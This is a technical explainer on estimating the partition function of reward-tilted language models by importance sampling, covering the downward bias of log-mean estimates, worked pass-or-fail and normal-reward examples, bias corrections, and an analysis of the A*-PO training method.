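# Estimating the partition function of reward-tilted language models by importance sampling

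## The partition function of a reward-tilted language model and how sampling estimates it

Reward tilting makes a new language model from an existing one by multiplying the probability of every possible response by the exponential of its reward, which favors high-reward responses. It then divides by a constant, the partition function Z, so that the probabilities sum to one again. The name comes from statistical physics, where a sum of the same form normalizes the probabilities of a physical system's states. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) explains the correspondence, in which the reward acts as negative energy and the original model supplies the base measure.

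Several methods for training and testing language models need Z or, more often, its logarithm. Z is a sum over everything the model could write, so nobody can compute it exactly for a real model. Researchers usually estimate it by importance sampling, which draws responses from a distribution that is easy to sample and weights each one to correct for the difference between that distribution and the one of interest.

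### The target distribution

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, but here it helps to treat it as a single distribution over whole responses. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, set this out. The probability of a string is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, times the probability that a special end symbol comes next. Call the model π₀, the base model (many papers say "reference policy"), and write π₀(y|x) for the probability of response y to prompt x. A reward r(x, y) scores the response; it might come from a model of human preferences or from a program that checks a maths answer. The reward weight λ sets how hard the reward pulls. The target distribution π⋆ and its partition function are then

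π⋆(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(λ r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) exp(λ r(x, y))

Each prompt has its own Z. When λ = 0, the target is the base model and Z is 1. Adding a constant c to every reward multiplies Z by exp(λc) but does not change the target, so a value of Z means little without knowing the reward scale. Most papers write the weight λ as 1/β, though some use β for the weight itself.

People care about this particular distribution because a standard training objective has it as its optimum. Reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for a policy π (the model in training) that earns high rewards without straying far from the base model. The measure of straying is the KL divergence KL(π ‖ π₀), the average of log(π/π₀) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and swapping the two arguments generally changes its value. With natural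 logarithms its unit is the nat. For one prompt the objective is

J(π) = (average reward under π) − (1/λ) KL(π ‖ π₀)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out what happens without the second term: the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or spreads it over the few that tie. With the term in place, rewrite π₀ as π⋆ Z exp(−λr) inside the KL divergence. The rewards cancel and what remains is

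J(π) = (1/λ) [log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π⋆)]

Since log Z does not depend on π, the best policy is π⋆, which makes the last divergence zero. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially this proof. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same result with a Lagrange multiplier, assuming that rewards are bounded above and that the base model gives nonzero probability to anything π can produce. Fan also notes that common algorithms such as PPO and GRPO optimize surrogates for this objective. A trained model therefore differs from π⋆ by an amount that has to be determined empirically.

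### Why nobody can carry out the sum

Evaluating π₀ and r on one response takes little compute, but there are too many possible responses to evaluate them all. In the experiments of *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020), the model generates 40 tokens, or a couple of sentences, from a vocabulary of 50,096, so the sum has 50,096⁴⁰ terms, or about 10¹⁸⁸. Exact summation does work for some simple families of models. Re and colleagues mention probabilistic finite-state automata and context-free grammars, where dynamic programming can compute the sum exactly if the function to be averaged breaks into additive parts. There is no comparable shortcut for a transformer with an arbitrary reward.

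The problem is a little easier than the number of terms suggests. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) observe in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that Z depends on the responses only through their rewards. It is the average of exp(λr) over the base model's reward distribution, which is one-dimensional, so Z could be calculated from a formula if that distribution were known. Their method replaces each reward with its quantile among base-model responses. If the rewards are continuous, the quantiles are uniform between 0 and 1, and Z is (exp(λ) − 1)/λ for every prompt. However, this changes the reward, so the policy now maximizes rank and ignores the size of the gaps between scores.

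### What log Z is for

Taking logarithms in the definition of the target gives

log [π⋆(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] = λ r(x, y) − log Z(x)

The left side is the amount by which the ideal policy changes the log-probability of a response. The right side contains the reward and one unknown per prompt, log Z. Given a value for log Z, training becomes a regression that fits the policy's log-ratio to the right side by least squares. The responses can come from anywhere, including an old dataset, which is a large part of the method's appeal for Matrenok and colleagues. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) uses an estimated log Z in such a target, and *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) uses the same relation with a lagging copy of the policy in place of the base model. An error in log Z shifts the target for every response to that prompt by the same amount. If the value is too low, the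 regression pushes every response to be more probable than it should be, which cannot happen for all of them at once.

The second formula for J shows that its highest possible value on a prompt is (1/λ) log Z(x), which *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) describes as the ceiling on performance under the KL constraint. In reinforcement learning this is the optimal value of the prompt, V⋆(x). Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, estimate it from eight base-model responses per prompt before training starts, then subtract it from the reward of each new response. They use λ = 2 for the estimate, to keep it smooth, and λ = 1,000 in the regression. This seems to work well enough in their experiments, although the value they subtract is for a much gentler tilt than the one in their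 loss and so is not quite the V⋆ of the theory.

Log Z also tells an evaluator how far a trained policy is from its target. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, write the divergence in both directions:

KL(π ‖ π⋆) = average under π of [log(π/π₀) − λr] + log Z

KL(π⋆ ‖ π) = average under π⋆ of [log(π₀/π) + λr] − log Z

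The averages in the first line require only samples from the policy. The second line requires exact samples from the target π⋆, which are usually hard to get. They are worth getting when training may have dropped whole kinds of good response, because the second divergence is the one that grows large in that case. Underestimating log Z makes the first divergence look too small, and possibly negative, and the second too large.

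Finally, Z becomes the probability that the base model shows some behaviour if we replace exp(λr) with a function that is 1 when a response shows the behaviour and 0 when it does not. This amounts to a reward of 0 for the behaviour and minus infinity for everything else. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this with a classifier that labels outputs as harmful. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if the behaviour is improbable enough, a plain average over samples will almost certainly be zero.

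One popular family of methods does not need Z. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) trains on pairs of responses of which a person preferred one. It assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Solving the regression formula for r and subtracting one response's reward from the other's cancels log Z, which is the same for both. Matrenok and colleagues argue that training on comparisons can make one response less likely even when both are better than what the model currently writes. They therefore favor returning to absolute rewards, which brings log Z back into the formula.

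### The importance sampling identity

The simplest source of samples is the base model itself. Z is the average of exp(λr) over its responses, so one can draw N responses y₁, …, y_N from π₀, score them and take the mean:

Ẑ = (1/N) Σ_i exp(λ r(x, y_i))

Because Z is an average of exp(λr) under the base model, log Z lies between λ r_min and λ r_max if every reward lies between r_min and r_max. For rewards of 0 and 1, this range is 2 nats wide at λ = 2 and 1,000 nats wide at λ = 1,000. One nat in log Z is a factor of about 2.7 in Z. An estimate from base-model samples has the same bounds, so its logarithm is never wrong by more than λ(r_max − r_min). When λ is small enough, the bounds alone nearly determine log Z.

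Samples from another distribution q, the proposal, will also do. Multiply and divide each term of the sum by q(y|x):

Z(x) = Σ_y q(y|x) w(y) = average of w under q, where w(y) = π₀(y|x) exp(λ r(x, y)) / q(y|x)

The importance weight w is the unnormalized target probability of a response divided by its proposal probability. The estimate Ẑ is now the mean of the N weights, which reduces to the base-model estimate when q = π₀. A general proposal requires computing the probability of each sampled response under both models, and the weights may fall outside the range above.

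The identity holds only if q satisfies the support condition, which requires it to give positive probability to every response that contributes to Z. When rewards are finite, these are all the responses the base model can produce. If q misses some of them, their terms never enter the average, and Ẑ converges to a value below Z. Block and Shetty (2026) note in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* that no finite number of samples is enough when the proposal and target do not overlap at all. Language models usually give every token some small probability, so the condition tends to hold in theory, but sampling methods that cut off improbable tokens break it.

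Given the support condition, Ẑ is unbiased, meaning its expected value is exactly Z, for any N and any valid q. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) proves this from the linearity of expectation. A single estimate can still be far from Z, depending on how much the weights vary. The ideal proposal is the target π⋆ itself. Zhao and colleagues note that every weight would then equal Z, so one draw would suffice. But computing those weights requires the normalized probability of a response under π⋆, which already contains Z.

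Most of the uses above require log Z, so people estimate it with log Ẑ, the log-mean estimate. Although Ẑ is unbiased, log Ẑ underestimates log Z on average, by an amount that shrinks as N grows.

### Three possible responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and λ = 2.

| Response | Base probability | Reward | exp(2r) | Contribution to Z | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
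| A | 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.348 |
| B | 0.08 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.591 | 0.229 |
| C | 0.02 | 2 | 54.60 | 1.092 | 0.423 |

The contributions add up to Z = 2.583, so log Z = 0.949 nats, which is within the permitted range of 0 to 4. Response C, which the base model writes one time in fifty, contributes over two fifths of the total.

If we didn't know Z, we could estimate it from five draws. The first three rows below show possible results with the base model as the proposal. The last row uses a proposal that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so their weights are 2.25, 1.97 and 3.64.

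| Proposal | Draws | Ẑ | log Ẑ | Error in log Z (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | A A A A A | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.95 |
| Base model | A A B A A | 2.28 | 0.82 | −0.13 |
| Base model | A A A C A | 11.72 | 2.46 | +1.51 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | A B A C B | 2.42 | 0.88 | −0.07 |

With the base model, the most likely outcome is five A's, at 59%, followed by four A's and a B, at 26%. Ẑ is therefore too low about 85% of the time, and occasional large overestimates, mostly from runs that include C, bring its average up to Z. The second proposal draws C often enough that C's weight can be modest. All of this proposal's weights lie between 1.97 and 3.64, so even a single draw gives log Z to within 0.35 nats. However, the proposal was chosen with the answer already available in the first table. A real model has no such table, and finding a good proposal without one takes most of the effort.

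### How far the proposal is from the target

The chi-square divergence from target to proposal is the variance of the ratio π⋆/q under the proposal q. Each weight is Z times that ratio, so the variance of Ẑ, as a fraction of Z², is the chi-square divergence divided by N. In the example, the divergence is 8.7 for the base model and 0.07 for the second proposal. With five draws, the standard deviation of Ẑ is about 130% of Z for the base model and 12% for the second proposal. The KL divergence from target to proposal ranks them the same way, at 1.20 nats and 0.03 nats, but it is less sensitive to a response like C, whose ratio is 21, because it uses the logarithm of the ratio. Block and Shetty derive sample sizes from both divergences.

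Both also require knowledge of the target, which a practitioner does not have. The practitioner has a list of weights and usually checks it by computing the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals N when all weights are the same and falls towards 1 when a single weight dominates. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) relates it to the chi-square divergence. For large N, the effective sample size as a share of N approaches 1/(1 + chi-square), which is about 10% for the base model here and 93% for the second proposal.

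The effective sample size can be badly misleading when there are few draws. Five draws of A have identical weights and so a perfect effective sample size of 5, although the estimate is off by almost a nat. The run that drew C, the response that matters most, has an effective sample size of only 1.2. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) doubt that the formula is even a reasonable approximation of what it is meant to measure, because its derivation relies on so many assumptions and approximations. A low value is a fair warning that the estimate depends on a few draws, but a high value may only mean that the important responses have not been drawn yet.

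## A pass-or-fail reward: why the logarithm of the estimate comes out too low

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems often uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Call p the pass rate, the probability that a base-model response to the prompt is correct. A failing response has weight exp(0) = 1 and a passing response has weight exp(λ), so

Z = 1 − p + p exp(λ)

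Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, use the same formula to study training with few samples. The estimate from N base-model responses looks just like it, with the observed share of passes in place of p. If K of the N responses pass, then

Ẑ = 1 − K/N + (K/N) exp(λ)

Since K has a binomial distribution, we can find the average of log Ẑ exactly by adding up N + 1 terms.

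### Too low on average, rarely much too high

The logarithm is a concave function, which means that its graph never rises above any of its tangent lines. The tangent at Z gives, for every positive number u,

log u ≤ log Z + (u − Z)/Z

We now set u = Ẑ and average both sides over all the samples one might draw. The last term averages to zero because Ẑ is unbiased, so the average of log Ẑ is at most log Z. This is Jensen's inequality for the logarithm, and the two sides are equal only if Ẑ comes out the same every time. If Ẑ is 50% too high, its logarithm is 0.41 nats too high, but if Ẑ is 50% too low, its logarithm is 0.69 nats too low, so errors that cancel when we average Ẑ still leave the average of log Ẑ too low.

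A second argument limits how often the estimate is far too high. Ẑ is never negative. If it were at least c times Z in more than a fraction 1/c of runs, those runs alone would lift its average above Z, which is impossible for an unbiased estimate. This is Markov's inequality. Setting c = exp(b) gives

P(log Ẑ ≥ log Z + b) ≤ exp(−b)

An overestimate of 5 nats or more therefore happens in fewer than one run in a hundred. Neither argument uses the pass-or-fail reward, so both apply to any nonnegative unbiased estimate of Z from any valid proposal. *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ancha and Roy, 2016) calls an estimate with both properties a stochastic lower bound. No comparable bound limits underestimates. With a pass-or-fail reward and base-model samples, the logarithm of the estimate can be too low by the whole of log Z, and usually is when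 passes are rare.

### How large the bias is

For large N there is a simple approximation. Write Ẑ = Z(1 + δ), where δ is the relative error. For small δ, log(1 + δ) is about δ − δ²/2. The average of δ is zero, and the average of δ² is the variance of a single weight divided by N Z². Writing CV² for the variance of w divided by Z², we get

log Z − average of log Ẑ ≈ CV²/(2N)

CV² equals the chi-square divergence from the target to the proposal. *DISA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula this way for a method that estimates log Z before training. Log-mean estimates of how probable a statistical model makes its data have the same mathematical form, and Nowozin (2018), in *Debiasing Evidence Approximations*, shows that their bias is of order 1/N.

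Taking the logarithm of each weight before averaging, rather than after, avoids handling very large numbers. By Jensen's inequality, the expected average of log w is also below log Z, but each logarithm involves only one sample, so drawing more samples doesn't bring the expected value closer to log Z. Wang and colleagues put this bias at roughly CV²/2 for every N. The two procedures are identical when N = 1. With base-model samples, log w is λ times the reward, so averaging the logarithms gives λ times the mean reward, which the training of the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models uses in place of log Z.

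### One pass in a hundred

For a hard problem with p = 0.01 and a reward weight of λ = 5, exp(λ) is 148.4, Z is 0.99 + 1.484 = 2.474, and log Z is 0.906 nats. The rare passing responses contribute 60% of Z.

Suppose we draw eight responses.

| Passes among 8 | Probability | Ẑ | log Ẑ | Error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.3% | 1.0 | 0.00 | −0.91 |
| 1 | 7.5% | 19.4 | 2.97 | +2.06 |
| 2 or more | 0.3% | 37.9 or more | 3.63 or more | +2.73 or more |

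The average of log Ẑ is 0.23, about a quarter of the true value, although the average of Ẑ is exactly 2.474. No single run gives an estimate close to the true value. By Markov's inequality, at most 12.7% of runs can overestimate log Z by 2.06 nats or more. The actual figure is 7.7%, so the bound is fairly tight here.

The approximate formula badly overestimates the bias here. With CV² = 35.1, it predicts a bias of 35.1/16 = 2.2 nats, which is more than log Z itself. The average estimate would then be negative, which is impossible because log Ẑ is never negative in this example. The formula fails because the expansion is accurate only for small relative errors, and a run with one pass has δ = 6.85. For that run, log(1 + δ) is 2.06, but the approximation δ − δ²/2 gives −16.6.

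More samples repair both the estimate and the formula:

| N | Runs with no pass | Average log Ẑ | Exact bias | CV²/(2N) | Standard deviation of log Ẑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 0.23 | 0.67 | 2.20 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.89 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.19 |

The formula is accurate once N is a few times CV². By then the bias is no longer the main problem. It shrinks as 1/N and the standard deviation only as 1/√N, so at N = 1,000 a typical run is off by ten times the bias, in either direction. Averaging the logarithms, by contrast, gives 0.05 on average in every row, a bias of 0.86 nats. (The approximation CV²/2 would put it at 17.6, again because single weights are nowhere near their mean.)

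The number of samples needed depends mainly on the pass rate. As λ grows, CV² levels off at (1 − p)/p, which is 99 in this example, so the relative error of Ẑ stops growing. But a run without a pass still estimates log Z as zero, while the true value keeps growing with λ. N must therefore be much larger than 1/p to make such runs very rare. Xu and colleagues find the same threshold in their bound on the squared error of the training target. Above about 1/p samples, the bound falls as (1 − p)/(pN). With far fewer samples, the error can be as large as λ, the full range of the scaled reward. So a sample size that is large enough for an easy prompt can be far too small for a hard one in the same training set.

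### Correcting the bias

If the bias is close to c/N for some unknown c, two sample sizes are enough to remove it. The jackknife, which Nowozin brought to this problem, compares the estimate from all N samples with the estimates that leave out one sample each. *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives* (2018) gives the first-order version, which amounts to

N × (log-mean estimate from all N) − (N − 1) × (average of the N leave-one-out estimates)

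Substituting log Z − c/N and log Z − c/(N − 1) for the two estimates gives exactly log Z, so the remaining bias is of order 1/N² or smaller. Repeating the procedure removes higher-order bias terms, as *Importance Weighted Hierarchical Variational Inference* (2019) shows for an estimate that is too high on average. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* uses a similar extrapolation to get an upper estimate of log Z.

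In the example with N = 1,000, one round of the jackknife cuts the bias from 0.018 to a few ten-thousandths of a nat, but the standard deviation is still about 0.19, so the correction hardly matters. With N = 8, where the bias is serious, the average estimate rises only from 0.23 to 0.37, and the standard deviation grows from 0.80 to 1.27. The 92% of runs with no pass still return zero, because leaving out one of eight failures doesn't change the estimate. Only runs with passes change, and a run with one pass now returns 4.78 instead of 2.97, which is further from the true value.

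The jackknife also loses the guarantee against large overestimates. The corrected estimate is 3.88 nats too high in 7.5% of runs, whereas Markov's inequality would allow at most 2.1%. Drawing more samples can avoid some of the added variance. *U-Statistics for Importance-Weighted Variational Inference* (2023) points out that the bias depends on the number of samples in each logarithm, not on the total number. One can therefore average over many small subsets of a larger pool, and the paper's experiment uses subsets of 8 and 7 from a pool of 24.

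Randomized truncation removes the bias completely. Let L_k be the log-mean estimate from the first k samples. The average of L_k approaches log Z as k grows, so log Z equals the average of L₁ plus the averages of all the later increments L₂ − L₁, L₃ − L₂ and so on. Because this sum is infinite, *SUMO* (2020) stops it after a random number of increments and divides each increment by the probability of reaching it, which makes up for the runs that stopped earlier.

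The drawback is that late increments, when they occur, get very large weights. Suppose a run reaches its k-th increment with probability 1/k². Three quarters of runs then stop after two samples. If a run lasts for 50 samples and the fiftieth is the first pass, the last increment is 1.37 nats, and dividing it by its probability of 1/49² gives about 3,300 nats, for a quantity whose true value is 0.91. *Bias-Free Scalable Gaussian Processes via Randomized Truncations* (2021) warns of high variance when long runs are too improbable, and *Unbiased Bayesian Inference for Population Markov Jump Processes via Random Truncations* (2015) notes that the simplest estimator of this family, which computes a single randomly chosen term, can have infinite variance. Making long runs more common reduces the variance, but the extra samples might as well be used for the ordinary estimate.

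### A*-PO: eight samples and a gentler tilt

A*-PO, the method of Brantley and colleagues, uses the log-mean estimate without any correction. Its estimate of a prompt's optimal value V⋆(x) is

V̂(x) = (1/λ) log Ẑ(x)

Because V̂ is fixed in advance, each step of fitting (1/λ) log(π/π₀) to r − V̂ needs only one response per prompt from the current policy. This takes less computation than PPO, which has to train a second network to predict rewards, or GRPO, which needs several responses per prompt at each step.

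The exact calculation may explain why the main experiments use λ = 2 to estimate V⋆ from eight samples, rather than the λ = 1,000 used in the regression. The table gives the true value and the average eight-sample estimate, both on the reward scale from 0 to 1.

| Pass rate | V⋆ at λ = 2 | Average V̂ at λ = 2 | V⋆ at λ = 1,000 | Average V̂ at λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.995 | 0.077 |
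| 0.1 | 0.247 | 0.207 | 0.998 | 0.568 |
| 0.5 | 0.717 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.995 |

At λ = 2 the bias is small for every pass rate. It is largest near p = 0.16, where it reaches 0.086 nats, or 0.043 on the reward scale. At λ = 1,000 the true value on the reward scale is nearly 1 for any prompt the base model can solve at all. The estimate is nearly 1 if at least one of the eight responses passes and exactly 0 if none does. For a pass rate of 0.01, the estimate is too low by 918 nats on average, or 0.918 on the reward scale.

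Brantley and colleagues prove that V̂ approaches the best reward among the N responses as λ goes to infinity, and their mean reward as λ goes to 0. For a prompt where one of eight responses passes, the estimate approaches 0.125 as λ goes to 0, and is 0.29 at λ = 2, 0.74 at λ = 8 and 0.998 at λ = 1,000.

But the gentler tilt creates a large mismatch with the regression. For a prompt with p = 0.01 and V̂ = 0.023, the regression's target log-ratio for a passing response is (1 − 0.023) × 1,000 = 977 nats. No policy can come close to fitting this target, because the total probability of passing responses can't exceed 1, so the policy can raise their probability by a factor of at most 100 on average, or 4.6 nats.

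Training probably still works because an error in V̂ has no effect on the average gradient when the responses come from the current policy. The error adds the same constant to the residual of every response to a prompt. In the gradient, that constant multiplies the average gradient of the policy's log-probability, which is zero because probabilities always sum to one. Brantley and colleagues use this cancellation in a proof for log-linear policies, a simple class, but the argument holds for any differentiable policy. The remaining gradient is the ordinary policy gradient for the objective J at λ = 1,000, with V̂ as a baseline, a number subtracted from the reward to make the gradient less noisy. A baseline should be near the typical reward, and the estimate at λ = 2 is much closer to that than the true V⋆ at λ = 1,000 would be early in training. In practice the cancellation is not quite exact,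 because each batch of 256 responses is used for two updates and the policy has already changed by the second.

The paper's theory instead bounds how far the trained policy's reward falls short of the optimum. One term of the bound shrinks as N^(−1/4), provided that every prompt has a pass rate of at least some v > 0. The paper gives v = 0.05 as an example of a reasonable floor, for which 50 base-model responses include a pass more than 90% of the time. The error bound for V̂ behind this result seems to need a further condition when λ is large. The proof bounds the slope of V̂, as a function of the pass rate, by 1/(λv). This bound holds at the true pass rate, but the slope can be far steeper near an observed rate of zero. With p = 0.05, λ = 1,000 and N = 8, two thirds of runs have no pass and an error of 0.997, while a slope of 1/(λv) would allow an error of only 0.001. With v = 0.05, the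 bound does hold at λ = 2, where the slope never exceeds 3.2 and 1/(λv) is 10. At larger λ, it would need N to be well above 1/v, the same threshold as before.

### What A*-PO achieved

The experiments compare A*-PO with PPO, GRPO and REBEL, a method that regresses on differences between rewards. The largest comparison trains Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight base model, on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and tests it on the 500 problems in MATH500. The hours for A*-PO include the time to draw the eight initial responses.

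| Method | Training hours | KL from base model | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 62.8% |
| PPO | 20.53 | 0.133 | 74.4% |
| GRPO | 20.15 | 0.172 | 73.2% |
| REBEL | 14.67 | 0.124 | 74.6% |
| A*-PO | 11.01 | 0.078 | 76.2% |

A*-PO clearly saves time, but its gain in accuracy is less clear, because the sampling error on 500 problems is about two percentage points, and on the 1.5B and 3B versions of the model A*-PO was level with the others or slightly behind the best of them. GRPO also had only two responses per prompt, whereas Xu and colleagues give it 16. In a test with much longer responses, using a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, A*-PO averaged 21.6% accuracy on four sets of competition problems, compared with 21.5% for PPO and 21.0% for GRPO. A*-PO took 49 hours and the other two about 90. Overall, eight samples per prompt were enough to match methods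 that do not estimate log Z.

Brantley and colleagues also varied N from 1 to 32 with the 3B model. Training reward rose almost steadily with N, but accuracy on MATH500 began to level off at N = 8. They suggest that this is related to what the trained models can achieve. The final accuracy lies between the base model's chance of passing at least once in four attempts and its chance in eight, so eight samples may be about enough to put V̂ at the right level. Another possible explanation is noise in V̂. At a pass rate of 0.1 and N = 8, the standard deviation of V̂ is about 0.20 on the reward scale, five times the bias. Extra samples mostly reduce the noise in this baseline, which helps less and less once V̂ varies less than the rewards themselves.

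In a separate test, they varied λ in the first stage from 0, which gives the mean reward, to 8. Results improved as λ increased, so the main runs, which used λ = 2, did not use the best setting tested. They expect that a λ above 8 would make V̂ too optimistic, setting a level of reward that the model cannot reach.

### Prompts with no passes

When all eight responses fail, V̂ is exactly 0. The main experiments kept such prompts so that every method trained on the same problems, but these prompts contribute very little at first. The policy starts out equal to the base model, so the log-ratio is 0, and a failed response also has r − V̂ = 0. The loss on them is therefore zero until the policy produces a pass.

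This may be why dropping these prompts did no harm. Brantley and colleagues tried filtering with values of N from 2 to 32, and accuracy on MATH500 stayed close to that of the unfiltered runs. With N = 8, filtering reduced training time by 28% and gave the highest accuracy. They reason that reinforcement learning rarely teaches a model to solve problems that its base model never solves. But eight failures are weak evidence that the base model never solves a problem. If its pass rate on a prompt is 0.1, it fails all eight attempts 43% of the time, and if its pass rate is 0.25, it does so 10% of the time. The filter must have removed a fair number of solvable problems, but this apparently didn't matter much when thousands of others remained.

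### When the responses are not fresh

A*-PO can tolerate a poor estimate because it keeps drawing new responses from the policy it is training. Large training systems often use responses from a slightly older copy of the policy, and then V̂ is no longer merely a baseline, because its error does not cancel in the average gradient. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* adapts A*-PO to this setting by computing V̂ from a group of the older copy's responses and training on those same responses. The pass rate in the formula is now that of a partly trained model, so fewer groups will lack a pass on problems where training has helped.

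*Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) studies this kind of objective and finds that the advantage estimate (reward minus baseline) suggested by the theory can make the target unstable when the group is finite. It recommends subtracting the group's mean reward instead and adding the constant 1/λ, which made training more robust in its experiments.

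## A normally distributed reward score: how many samples an estimate needs

With a pass-or-fail reward, there are only two possible weights, and the estimate depends mostly on whether any sampled response passes. A reward model trained on human preferences gives a continuous score, so the responses that contribute most to the estimate lie along the upper tail of a distribution. In the simplest case, λr is normally distributed under the base model, with mean m and standard deviation s. If the rewards for a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, then s is simply λ.

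### Exact values

Write λr = m + sz, where z is a standard normal variable. Z is then exp(m) times the average of exp(sz), and completing the square in the normal density gives

exp(sz) × exp(−z²/2) = exp(s²/2) × exp(−(z − s)²/2)

The right side is a constant times another normal density, centered at s. Therefore

log Z = m + s²/2

and under the target distribution z is normal with mean s and standard deviation 1. The average target response scores s standard deviations above the base model's average. For s = 4, only about one base-model response in 32,000 scores that high.

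The log ratio of target to base probability is λr − log Z = sz − s²/2. Its average under the target is the KL divergence from target to base model, which is s² − s²/2 = s²/2. The average squared ratio under the base model is exp(s²), so the chi-square divergence is exp(s²) − 1.

| s | log Z − m (nats) | exp(KL) | Chi-square divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 54 |
| 4 | 8 | 3,000 | 9 million |
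| 5 | 12.5 | 270,000 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |

The last two columns give two candidates for the number of samples an estimate needs. When N equals the chi-square divergence, the standard deviation of Ẑ equals Z, so a standard error of 10% takes a hundred times as many samples. The count based on the KL divergence is far smaller and is a better guide to when the estimate starts to work. Even this count grows exponentially in λ², which is why some methods raise the reward weight in steps.

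### What a small sample misses

Among N draws from a normal distribution, roughly N exp(−z²/2) fall near z standard deviations above the mean, ignoring factors that vary slowly. Each of them adds exp(sz) to the sum of the weights (leaving out the common factor exp(m)). The logarithm of their joint contribution is therefore

ln N − z²/2 + sz

This is largest at z = s, where the target's own responses lie. But the sample runs out of draws where the expected number falls to about one, at z = √(2 ln N). If that point is beyond s, which means that ln N is above s²/2, the sample includes the responses that dominate Z and the estimate is about right. If not, the largest draw dominates the sum, which is then about exp(s√(2 ln N)). Dividing by N gives

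log Ẑ ≈ m + s√(2 ln N) − ln N

and subtracting this from m + s²/2 gives a shortfall of

(s/√2 − √(ln N))² nats

Physicists encountered this problem when using the Jarzynski equality to estimate a free energy difference from an average of exp(−W) over repeated experiments, where W is the work in units of thermal energy. Here −W corresponds to λr. Palassini and Ritort (2011), in *Improving free-energy estimates from unidirectional work measurements*, derived the shortfall for a wide class of work distributions. Suárez, Silbey and Oppenheim (2011), in *Phase transition in the Jarzynski estimator of free energy differences*, worked through the case of normally distributed work.

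The formula is exact only in the limit where s² and ln N are both large. A numerical calculation of the average log-mean estimate shows that the formula is much too optimistic at realistic sizes.

| s | N | Shortfall by the formula (nats) | Actual average shortfall (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 8 | 4.4 | 7.2 |
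| 5 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

For s = 4, log Z exceeds the mean of λr by 8 nats, and eight samples recover only about half of that gap. With 1,000 samples, the estimate is still almost a nat too low. Palassini and Ritort work out the missing corrections, which come from the slowly varying factors. For a normal distribution, they find that the estimate is still too low by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, at N = exp(KL).

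Suárez and colleagues also describe a second threshold, at exp(s²) samples. Between exp(s²/2) and exp(s²) samples, the average estimate is roughly right, but its fluctuations still come from the few largest draws. The central limit theorem applies only above exp(s²), where the usual error bars become valid. For s = 4, this second threshold is about 9 million samples.

If the score really is normal, we can avoid this problem by estimating m and s² from the sample and computing m + s²/2 directly. This estimate is unbiased, and at s = 4 its standard deviation is about 0.4 nats with 1,000 samples. With eight samples it is 4.5 nats, which makes the estimate nearly useless. The larger risk is that the tail is not normal, as the formula assumes. Palassini and Ritort checked this in experiments that pulled DNA hairpins open and let them refold, because combining the two directions gives a more reliable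 reference value. In one experiment the work was close to normal but slightly asymmetric. The mean-and-variance formula was wrong by 4.3 units of thermal energy (equivalent to nats) for unfolding and 2.9 for refolding, and the exponential average of 36 measurements was wrong by about 6. Correcting the exponential averages for the shortfall predicted for a normal tail brought them into agreement with the reference, even with only five measurements. But for a hairpin whose work distribution was far from normal, the corrected value depended heavily on the assumed shape of the tail.

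A reward model presents the same difficulty. Many reward distributions have an upper limit, unlike the normal distribution, and we can learn little from eight or even a thousand responses about the distribution of scores four or five standard deviations above the mean.

### The exp(KL) threshold

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, show that the threshold does not depend on the score being normal. Let KL be the divergence from target to proposal, and let R be the log ratio of target to proposal probability for a response drawn from the target, so that the average of R is KL. Their theorem has two halves. For any t ≥ 0, if N = exp(KL + t), then

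average of |Ẑ/Z − 1| ≤ exp(−t/4) + 2 √P(R > KL + t/2)

and if N = exp(KL − t), then for any δ between 0 and 1,

P(Ẑ ≥ (1 − δ)Z) ≤ exp(−t/2) + P(R ≤ KL − t/2)/(1 − δ)

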